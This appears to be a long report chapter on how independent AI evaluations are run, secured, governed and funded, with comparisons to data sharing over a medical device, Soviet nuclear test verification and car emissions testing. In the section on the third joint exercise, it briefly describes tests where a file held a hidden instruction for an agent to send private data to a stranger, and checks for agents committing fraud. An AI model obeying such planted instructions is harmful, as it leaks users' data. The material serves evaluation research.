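None of these plans stops a developer from seeing questions that it answers on its own servers. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as half of a larger problem. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to hide and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to hide and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

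P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

meaning that each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need the model's weights or training details, which the owner protects from competitors. The owner doesn't need the test questions as such, but it may want to watch the evaluator's activity to make sure that it stays within agreed limits, and it would then see the questions.

Some developers offer not to store certain customers' queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. They report that ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles, to avoid exposing its fully private set. The maintainers of inspect_evals want a trusted protocol for private tests, which would have to specify who can see each side's secrets.

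One solution is a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the test and gives each side only what it needs. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to hand over their models, which are their most valuable asset, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary completely.

A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, aims to do the same job with hardware. It encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also produces a signed hash of the software inside the enclave. Before sending anything, the developer and the evaluator can compare this with the hash of the software they agreed to. The developer then uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

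Trask and colleagues used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent nonprofit, encrypted the prompts and graded the decrypted answers. The setup was meant to keep the prompts from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own prompts.

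This is a big advance on a 2024 pilot in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI institute and Anthropic tested the old public model GPT-2 on five rows of data. But the evaluators still had to trust Google heavily. In theory, an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude against the user. Here Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI accepted the setup knowing that it could not inspect all of the code. Removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published source.

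Google employs about half of the people who wrote *Double Blind Evals*, though the paper acknowledges these weaknesses. A rival cloud company could host the next trial, which would remove the most obvious weakness. The model tested, Flash Lite, was a small one that ran on a single graphics chip. The paper calls it "frontier-class", but Google had much stronger models by November 2026. Testing those would require secure connections among many chips. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than the extra computing, which they put at under 5 percent.

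Enclaves also suit a list of questions better than an agent that needs to browse the web, because the code inside must not send data out. And a developer can't help improve a test it can't see. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's comment on an early outside audit, that the company could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known their methods. They reply that developers could instead give evaluators more information about the model.

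An evaluator who can't see the weights also needs proof that the model in the enclave is the one the public will use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device that would confirm which model was tested and show each side only the final result. The private testing has a prototype in existing enclaves, but the full device is still a proposal.

Cryptography could provide similar proof without special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer first commits to a fixed set of weights. An auditor then chooses the test, and the developer proves that the result came from those weights. The developer can't switch to a better model after seeing the test, and the auditor never sees the weights. The method covers the general design behind open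 models such as Llama and Qwen2.5, but that falls short of a trial on a company's secret frontier model.

However, the developer has to run the calculation, so it would apparently see the auditor's questions. Bucknall and colleagues made the same criticism of two earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits. The first test is protected because the weights are already fixed when the questions arrive, but the auditor would need new questions for the developer's next model.

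## Who controls and pays for a neutral body

Sealed test items need a keeper, and most schemes for hiding them rely on somebody whom both the developer and the evaluator trust. A shared repository needs the same trust, since its staff decide what to accept and who can read it. Calling such a body neutral doesn't tell anyone much. It is more useful to ask six questions that a charter, a contract or a set of accounts can answer:

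1. Who appoints the body's head, and who can dismiss them?
2. Who funds it, and how soon could they stop?
3. Who chooses the tests, including the scoring rules?
4. Who runs the models, and could anyone else repeat the runs?
5. Who may publish the results, and can anyone delay or veto them?
6. Who can withdraw access to the models, data or computing power?

A body can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, nobody could withdraw its access to the model, because anyone can download the weights, and CAISI published its protocol. But CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary had used an earlier DeepSeek test to argue against relying on foreign AI. People who call CAISI open and people who call it political may both be right, because they are answering different questions.

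### Three joint tests by government institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint testing exercises. Its members are public bodies that do not sell models, so the exercises give some idea of how much testers differ when none has a commercial stake.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* covers the first exercise, a pilot in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on the same two public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Its F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's answer that is right and R is the share of the right answer that the model included.

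| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States even used the same examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the code that picked out the model's final answer and to the limit on how much the model could write. If the margins in the table are standard errors, the remaining gap of 1.6 points between the American and British scores is about twice its own standard error,

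√(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.8 points,

so it may not be pure chance. The British institute apparently used different worked examples, which could account for it.

On SQuAD 2.0, the American institute, which had spent time improving its prompt, scored 9.4 points above the British one. The American prompt had the model reason first and gave it strict instructions, while the other two institutes used basic instructions and no reasoning. No institute had made a mistake, so more debugging would not have closed the gap. The institutes' solution was to report a range of scores for different prompting strategies.

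The two benchmarks show roughly how much a shared store of logs could achieve. The shared logs helped to remove an error and explained a difference in method, but they did not eliminate that difference. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, because technical staff met every week and everyone could download the model.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). In the exercise's multilingual part, Singapore tested whether the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 worked in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Three runs in English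 and two in Japanese were consistent enough that the institutes analysed only one run per language. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese prompts, using the same settings in slightly different computing environments.

Grading was less consistent than the runs. Singapore used a language model as the judge, and each institute had people check the responses in its own languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) notes that the judge and the human graders disagreed more than 5 percent of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate reached 18.9 percent in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. Some human graders also changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Different people graded each language, so a gap between the Korean and French results, for example, could come from the graders as well as the models.

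The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the first, which gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether the models would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. In some tasks the user's request was harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger.

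Two AI judges graded the results this time, and they disagreed with people even more often. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed 15 to 36 percent of the time and the other 23 to 41 percent. The judges were usually too lenient. Some, for instance, passed an agent that had started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Errors this large can greatly distort a model's score. If people passed a model on 46 percent of tasks, and a judge disagreed with them on 25 percent of tasks, always in the model's favour, the judge would give it 71 percent.

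The UK institute led the other strand, on cybersecurity. Together with the EU AI Office and Australia, it ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles. All three started with the same temperature, ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then varied the settings separately. This was a better design than the pilot's, in which the institutes discovered afterwards what they had done differently.

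Most of the variations made little difference. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit had almost no benefit. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Faults in the test environment may also have lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of them in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's, and the instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong file name. These results may not apply to stronger models, which could make better use of a higher token limit.

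Temperature affected one of the two models, but Seah and colleagues are inconsistent about which. Their detailed results show that Model E got worse at higher temperatures while Model F hardly changed, but they swap the two models in their list of key findings. The detailed results are probably right, because Model E's average score on one benchmark fell by about 39 percent between the lowest and highest temperatures. The institutes had divided the analysis among themselves, which may explain the error. Anyone with the item-level data could check which version is correct in minutes.

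### What the best-practice guide kept

In July 2026 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its best-practice guide for outside evaluators. The guide draws on "the work of Network members" but does not mention the three exercises, so readers have to infer the connection from what the guide and the exercises have in common.

Several of the guide's recommendations match problems that the institutes ran into. For example, it recommends keeping full logs, which is how the institutes found the errors in their pilot, and its advice to fit prompts to the purpose of the test suits the SQuAD results. It also recommends repeated trials, and suggests using several AI judges and measuring how often they agree, as well as checking them against people. It describes agreeing on methods before collecting data as best practice. This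 is called preregistration, which the institutes had discussed after the pilot.

The guide leaves out agentic evaluations and refers readers to other publications for them, although most of the third exercise's lessons were about agents. It also does not cover who should lead a joint test or run the models.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed at a 2025 meeting in San Diego that evaluators should report enough for others to replicate their results, according to the network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. But they left open what evaluators should keep private, and participants did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be. A repository with fixed fields would need fairly definite answers to both questions.

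### Design authority without infrastructure

Even among public institutes, a few members made most of the decisions. In a study led from the University of Oxford, Adan and colleagues set out to measure this by separating design authority (the power to decide what a test contains) from infrastructure authority (control of the resources the test runs on).

They also divide design authority into two levels. Framework authority is the power to set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. Content authority is only the power to add tasks, data or languages within rules someone else has set. An evaluator has infrastructure authority if it controls its resources for the funded period and no provider can take them back at will. A research grant therefore counts in full, while free computing credits from an AI company count only in part.

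Combining the two kinds of authority gives four configurations:

- *Extractive collaboration*: the participant has little or no say over the design and doesn't control the infrastructure. It supplies data or labour to other people's evaluations.
- *Dependent innovation*: the participant designs the test but can't run or continue it without resources that others control.
- *Constrained independence*: the participant has design authority and at least partial control of the infrastructure, but lacks the money or staff to do more.
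- *Execution without design*: the participant runs tests that others designed.

The researchers applied this scheme to twelve African evaluation projects from late 2022 to 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. They classified four as extractive collaborations, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. In one of the extractive cases, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed. IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, is a case of dependent innovation. An African research community led it, but the project had to combine support from five short-term sources.

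Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and neither was expensive. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of high-end processor time, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant, to study speech recognition. A South African team used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers to measure sentiment in tweets. The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of hardware can't be why the African hospitals had no part in the analysis.

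The researchers then coded each of the ten members' roles in the joint testing exercises to see whether the same division appears among richer institutions.

The table counts only the exercises in which a member had a recorded role.

| Members | Led the exercise | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan and the United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
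| Australia | Never | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | Never | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | Never | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | Never | 1 of 2 | Never |
| Kenya | Never | Never | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | Never | Never | Never |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. The EU AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests but has no recorded part in designing them. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models either, so national income can't fully explain who runs them.

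The AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's annotators were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they had no control over the judges. Adan and colleagues say they can't tell from their records whether this division of work caused the errors.

Their main finding is that projects with design authority but no infrastructure authority never achieved more than partial independence. They concede that their definitions partly build in this link, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their coding rules seem to go further, defining "partial" independence as controlling the design and publication while depending on infrastructure that somebody else can withdraw. A project with design authority and only borrowed infrastructure could hardly have scored higher, so the finding mostly restates the definition.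 The more informative result is that nine of the twelve projects had no infrastructure authority of their own.

The study has other stated limits. Its twelve projects aren't a representative sample. The researchers worked from public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's, and most contracts were secret. Canada and Kenya may have chosen not to run models. Three coders agreed on each classification by discussion, so the categories are matters of judgement. AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations that the researchers used for comparison, fits some projects poorly. Two of the three joint exercises also appear among the African cases, so the second part of the study is not an independent check on the first.

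The recommendations hold up better than the headline finding because they don't depend on it. Adan and colleagues want each participant in a joint test to lead at least one category of harm, get direct access to the models, and be free to publish separately and reuse the data and tools. A repository's membership rules could allow separate publication and reuse. Direct access would be harder to provide, because a repository of results doesn't contain the models that members would need to run.

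### The American centre and the White House

CAISI, now CAISSI, does well on infrastructure, as its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed, but is weak on appointment and publication. By November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing, and it reportedly answered informally to the White House.

An informal reporting line makes neutrality especially hard to check, because no document sets out what the White House may ask for. A temporary head is easier to replace than one with a fixed term. None of this shows that politicians have changed a result. But if the centre doesn't publish, outsiders can't look for the usual signs of interference, such as a suite of tests that changes without explanation or a favoured company that never does badly.

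Closeness to the White House arguably helps the centre. American testing of frontier models is largely voluntary, so the centre has to persuade companies to hand over unreleased models, and a company will hesitate to refuse an office that has the president's attention. Political backing may also protect the centre's budget and make it easier to get intelligence about real threats. Perhaps most importantly, the government might be more likely to act on bad results from an evaluator in its inner circle. The Belfer Center found that only one of 211 adverse findings by outside evaluators received a binding government response.

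These benefits may be worth having for a government that wants advice, but they do little for a company, court or foreign regulator that needs a result it can trust without trusting the administration. The centre could serve both the government and these outside users if it had a written mandate, a head with a fixed term and a duty to publish its methods and scores by a deadline, except for dangerous details.

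Political pressure could also reach private evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 discussion draft in Congress that would make the centre the main body licensing independent verifiers of frontier models. If it became law while the centre still answered informally to the White House, even an evaluator that took no government money could lose its licence for political reasons.

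The centre's international role has also shrunk. Its predecessor helped to lead the 2024 pilot, gave only some input on the second exercise and took no part in the third. Yet the institutes in the third exercise used the centre's version of Cybench, one of the two sets of hacking puzzles, because the centre had made the code public. An institute's published work remains useful to others after the institute loses interest or changes its politics.

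### Evaluators who depend on developers

Private evaluators can appoint their own heads and choose their own tests, but they usually need a developer's permission to access an unreleased model.

Kalkar and colleagues distinguish two usual arrangements. In one, a company chooses whether to give an evaluator access and may restrict what the evaluator reports. In the other, the company commissions and pays for the evaluation, which creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic has recently gone further and worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. Such a practice could supply the staff that small nonprofits lack, but it would begin with close business ties to one of the companies that most need testing.

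Free access can create dependence too. Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the help of free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked for the company. Adan and colleagues found that none of the commercial credit programmes they examined published its rules on what researchers may publish, and that researchers had to apply again when their credits ran out. Researchers who expect to reapply have a reason to soften their criticism of a company, even if it never objects to a paper.

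Publication can also depend on the developer. METR's confidentiality agreement with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol let the company block some conclusions, though it doesn't appear to have done so. An evaluator can write an honest report under such an agreement, but readers can't know whether the developer blocked others.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October 2026 concerned a less formal kind of access. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while two of them blamed their contact with outside evaluators. By OpenAI's account, it enforced a confidentiality rule of the kind most companies have; by the two employees' account, it punished people for helping with oversight. In either case, the company decided what its staff could tell an evaluator, and the evaluators had no say.

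A contract could make such disputes less likely by listing what staff may discuss with evaluators and naming someone outside the company to rule on doubtful cases. It would also protect the company, since an employee who leaked trade secrets could no longer claim to have been helping with an evaluation.

Critics also accuse evaluators of ideological ties, because many evaluators move in the same circles as developers' staff and share their worries about catastrophe. This is a weak objection to a particular measurement, which a sceptic could check in a repository's logs, but a stronger one to the choice of tests. A group that worries mostly about biological weapons will do a lot of careful work on biology but may never test hiring software for bias. That is a good reason to let lawmakers choose the risks, as Kalkar and colleagues propose.

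The security company Gray Swan says it has tried to avoid the problem of payment by funding its public assessments of AI models itself. But TechCrunch reported in late 2026 that Gray Swan had built twelve tests with Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and also makes its own models. No evidence suggests that Nvidia biased the tests, and a large technical partner may well have improved them. Still, Gray Swan's statement covers who pays for the tests, not who chose them. Gray Swan could clarify this by publishing which tests Nvidia worked on, what Nvidia contributed, and how Nvidia's models score on those tests compared with the rest. Also, if a company funds its own assessments but has the developers it assesses as customers, their fees support the assessments indirectly.

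### Four ways to pay

*Fees from the tested firm* are the easiest money to raise. They keep the evaluator out of government budgets, which protects it from political appointments and spending cuts, and a company that pays for a test will usually supply the model. But the company can also choose its evaluator. AEF-1's rule that no payment may depend on the result helps, but a company that dislikes its result can still hire a different evaluator next time.

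A company can benefit from this even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that three evaluators use different methods, and each has a 30 percent chance of clearing a certain borderline model, independent of the others. If the company can learn enough about their methods to pick the one most likely to clear it, its chance of success can be as high as

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 percent.

If somebody else assigns the evaluator at random, the chance is 30 percent.

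Under *a levy through an intermediary*, companies pay into a common fund according to a formula, such as a share of their revenue, and the intermediary picks and pays the evaluators. No company then knows whether its money went to the people who tested its model. Kalkar and colleagues ask how to make verifiers financially independent of companies without burdening taxpayers, and a levy meets those two requirements better than the alternatives.

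The pressure moves to the intermediary. Whoever appoints its board can influence every evaluation at once, so interested parties would compete for seats. A voluntary fund is also fragile. If three large companies each contribute 30 percent of the budget, any one of them can remove that share by leaving. A compulsory levy avoids this but needs a law. Even then, a company could pay the levy and refuse to provide its model, unless the law also required access.

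*Public money* protects the tests from the companies and can pay for work that no company would commission, such as tests in languages with few customers. But it leaves appointments and publication open to influence from the government of the day, as the American centre's position shows, and a legislature can cut the budget after an unwelcome result. Funding for several years at a time would help. Money from several governments would help more, because each could monitor the others, although the joint exercises suggest that the members with the most staff would still make most of the decisions.

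*Philanthropy* is independent of companies and governments, at least when the donor has no stake in them. Under the rules Adan and colleagues use, an evaluator controls grant-funded resources until the money runs out, and the Hewlett Foundation had no say in the design of Sunbird's study. However, all twelve African projects relied on time-limited resources, and none had secured a permanent team, dedicated computing and a mandate lasting several years. Donors also fund the subjects they care about. If a few donors support most of the field, the accusation of ideological ties becomes harder to dismiss, even if they never comment on a result.

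Deciding who can withdraw a closed model requires either a legal power, such as the European Commission's right to demand access, or a contract that fixes the access before anyone knows the result. None of the four ways to pay decides this.

A repository can fund its functions separately. Storing results costs little compared with running agents for hours, so a modest grant could support the store while a levy paid for new tests. The store is also easier to protect than sealed test items. If several members in different countries each keep a full copy of the published records, no funder or government can shut the store down by withdrawing. Every Eval Ever already lets outsiders contribute records and never deletes them, though its maintainers decide what to admit. Sealed test items can't be copied as freely because each extra copy could leak, so their keeper needs much stricter rules on appointment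 and access than the keeper of the results.

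## What happened when other fields pooled disputed measurements

None of the AI repositories described so far has a public record of settling a dispute between a developer and a regulator. Every Eval Ever had rules for contested results when its paper appeared, but nobody had contested one. Government institutes used shared logs to resolve some disagreements in their joint tests, but they were all public bodies with nothing to sell. Opponents have shared measurements for longer in medicine, arms control and car regulation.

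### Medtronic's bone-growth protein

Medtronic, an American medical device maker, sells a protein called rhBMP-2 that makes bone grow. Surgeons use it in spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, instead of grafting bone from the patient's hip. From 2006, researchers began to report side effects that earlier studies hadn't mentioned, according to *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2*. In June 2011, staff of the US Senate Finance Committee opened an inquiry. They found that Medtronic had been heavily involved in drafting and editing journal articles by doctors who consulted for it. After that, a new analysis by the company would have persuaded few of its critics.

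In August 2011, Medtronic agreed to give its data to the Yale University Open Data Access Project. Yale invited applications and chose two teams, one at the University of York and one at Oregon Health & Science University. Both teams received individual records for 2,091 patients from 17 trials, along with the trial protocols, internal reports and 1,229 reports of harm that the US Food and Drug Administration had received.

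The teams had the same questions, money and time. Each wrote its own protocol and deposited it with Yale, and neither knew what the other was doing. The teams sent any questions for Medtronic through a coordinator at Yale. A Medtronic representative was among the reviewers who commented on the drafts. Both teams published in June 2013.

Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) later compared the two reviews in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials of recombinant human bone*. Their group included members of both review teams and people who ran the Yale project, so it wasn't disinterested. The table gives risk ratios (the chance of an outcome with rhBMP-2 divided by the chance without it), with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

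| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion, all operations | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | No combined figure |
| Successful fusion, surgery from the front | No separate figure | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) |
| Successful fusion, surgery from the back | No separate figure | 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Cancer within 24 months | No figure | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer within 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

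York found that the product made successful fusion more likely, but Oregon found no clear effect. York had combined all types of operation because it saw no sign that the effect differed between them, while Oregon analyzed them separately because the operations and their risks differ. Low and colleagues consider both choices defensible.

The grouping doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, though. A standard way to combine Oregon's two estimates is to average their logarithms, giving each the weight 1/SE²:

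ln RR = (w₁ ln RR₁ + w₂ ln RR₂) / (w₁ + w₂).

The result is a risk ratio of about 1.10, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.25, which still includes no effect. York's statistical model and its choice of trials probably account for the rest. York had requested and received patient records from a trial that Medtronic hadn't sponsored. Oregon knew about the trial but didn't request its records.

The teams' cancer estimates nearly agreed at 48 months, when both found that the risk roughly doubled and neither could rule out chance. But Oregon also reported a significant increase at 24 months, for which York gave no figure. Oregon advised caution about this result because the cancers were of different kinds, and the absolute risk was low. People could therefore still have quoted an independent review of the full data either to alarm patients or to reassure them.

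The teams' advice also differed. The York team thought the reduction in pain was too small to matter clinically and wanted surgeons to explain the benefits and possible harms so that patients could choose. The Oregon team had difficulty identifying any clear use for the product. The people who wrote the comparison disagreed about how much these differences mattered.

Sharing the data mostly ended the dispute about the record, since both teams worked from the same patients and got similar results on most outcomes. People could still disagree about the methods and the consequences of the findings. Sharing also couldn't fix flaws in the trials, nearly all of which Medtronic had sponsored, because no reanalysis could recover what a trial hadn't recorded. York had this problem even with the trial from outside Medtronic, which it left out of its analysis of harms because the investigators had recorded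 harms differently and without dates.

The lasting change was that Yale made the data available to other researchers on request, so a third team that disliked both ways of grouping the operations could try another.

### The size of Soviet nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate didn't approve it for another 16 years, but both countries said they were complying. From 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported that some Soviet tests were well over the limit.

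The centre had no instruments at the Soviet test sites. It measured seismic waves at stations elsewhere and converted their magnitude *M* into a yield *q* (the energy released, in kilotons) with a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction.

The constants A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much more of a seismic wave than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so without a correction a Soviet explosion looks bigger than it was. American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

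In 1977, the Air Force's scientific panel unanimously agreed to a correction. But it recommended only about half of what the data suggested, because it didn't want to miss a violation, as van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain. The scale is logarithmic, so half a correction still leaves the square root of the original error. If the error in Kazakhstan had been as large as the one in Alaska, a factor of 3.75, the panel's choice would have left a factor of

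√3.75 ≈ 1.9,

and a legal test of 150 kilotons would have looked like one of about 290. Throughout most of the 1980s, the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The estimates also had random error. Officials described it as a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of the measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining several types of seismic wave would have reduced this. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, their average has a factor of

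K^(1/√Z),

so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the methods share. For that, the Americans needed to measure an explosion in Kazakhstan whose true size they knew.

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. They calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The method requires foreign staff at the test site, and it can't detect a secret test, because someone has to install the cable beforehand.

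At a summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to test both sides' methods on real explosions. Specialists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories worked out the details, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. No neutral body designed the test. Each country would set off a bomb at its own site, and both would measure the explosion there. The White House said in a statement of August 17, 1988, held by the Reagan Library, that each side could use the technique it had proposed. The Nevada explosion took place that day, and the one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan followed on September 14.

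The Nevada results embarrassed the Americans. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that Soviet seismic stations, which used the kind of method the Americans had dismissed, had measured it at 140 kilotons. American officials replied that the bomb was clearly below the limit.

They may well have been right. CORRTEX's claimed uncertainty was a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 160 kilotons fits any yield from about 123 to 208 kilotons. But the same reasoning applied to Soviet tests that had appeared slightly too large. Van der Vink and Paine note that all the corrected Soviet estimates fell within the expected scatter. The White House nevertheless announced, in another statement held by the Reagan Library, that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness. It did so on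 the day of the Kazakhstan explosion.

The two governments also exchanged data on earlier tests, including the yields of five Soviet ones. The American government refused to release the Soviet figures to the public, and a lawsuit to obtain them failed. A Soviet official had reportedly agreed to publication, although the former American negotiator said the two sides had never reached an agreement on it. Independent seismologists relied instead on a 1989 Soviet journal article that listed the yields of past tests. They had suitable readings from a station in Norway for four of the explosions, and their yield estimates for all four were within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures. Four explosions is a small sample, but the results suggest that seismic methods could be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

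The dispute between the governments mostly ended. In June 1990, they signed new rules that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site. That September, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) that American experts had lowered their estimates of past and current Soviet yields. The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation but couldn't tell whether the Soviets had always complied or had gone slightly over the limit a few times. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously eleven days later.

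The experiment deserves only part of the credit. The committee attributed the lower estimates to on-site measurements, better knowledge of Soviet geology, and new methods of analysis. The Cold War was also ending, which made both governments more willing to accept inspectors.

People still disagreed about why the dispute had lasted so long. The committee thought the government's inability to tell whether the Soviets were cheating was reason enough to demand stricter rules. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban on nuclear tests. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some in the government valued CORRTEX's limitations for this reason. Both writers were involved in the dispute. Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium with stations in the Soviet Union, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had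 set up its own stations there and joined the lawsuit. But their account would explain why better measurements did little to settle whether the United States should stop testing altogether.

### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

Carmakers can design their cars to suit a test, whereas Soviet bomb designers couldn't change the rock under Kazakhstan to suit the American formula. In Europe, a car's official carbon dioxide (CO₂) figure comes from a standard laboratory procedure that regulators wrote. Carmakers know exactly what the procedure involves and can design cars to do well on it without breaking any rule. Volkswagen went further and used software that detected when a car was being tested. That fraud concerned nitrogen oxides, a different pollutant, but it showed that laboratory results could be a poor measure of what a car emits on the road.

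In 2017, the European Union replaced its early-1990s test of cars' fuel use and CO2 emissions with the WLTP, which represents ordinary driving better. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit that helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating, has compared official figures with what drivers report. ICCT's *On the Way to ‘Real-World’ CO2 Values* (2024) draws on about 162,600 cars whose owners log their fuel use on a German website.

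The new test helped at first. For cars registered in Germany in 2018, emissions on the road were 33 percent above the official figure under the old test but only 8 percent above it under the new one. Then the gap started to grow again. Between 2018 and 2022, official emissions fell by about 7.3 percent, while emissions on the road fell by only 2.3 percent, according to the ICCT. With an initial gap of 8 percent, the ratio of road to official emissions in 2022 was therefore

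1.08 × (1 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.073) ≈ 1.14,

a gap of 14 percent. More than two thirds of the improvement that regulators saw in the laboratory had not reached the road.

Drivers who record every tank of fuel may not be typical, so the EU also began to collect data from the cars. New cars registered since 2021 must have a device that records fuel use and distance. Manufacturers collect the readings remotely or through a socket in the car, and national authorities read them at roadworthiness inspections. Both send the readings to the EU's European Environment Agency, as its *Real world emissions for cars and vans* (2024) sets out. The agency links each car's readings to its laboratory result.

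The first release covered 617,194 cars, or 7.2 percent of those registered in 2021. The Commission had filtered out another 288,231 vehicles, some because they had driven less than 500 kilometres, according to CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier*. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* gives the results:

| Fuel | Average gap | Extra CO₂ per kilometre | Implied official figure | Implied figure on the road |
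|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 23.7% | 34.6 g | About 146 g | About 181 g |
| Diesel | 18.1% | 27.8 g | About 154 g | About 181 g |

The last two columns come from dividing the extra emissions by the gap. In the laboratory, the average diesel car emitted about 8 grams more per kilometre than the average petrol car, but on the road there was almost no difference. At least for this sample, a policy that favoured petrol cars because of their official figures would have rewarded a difference that hardly existed outside the laboratory.

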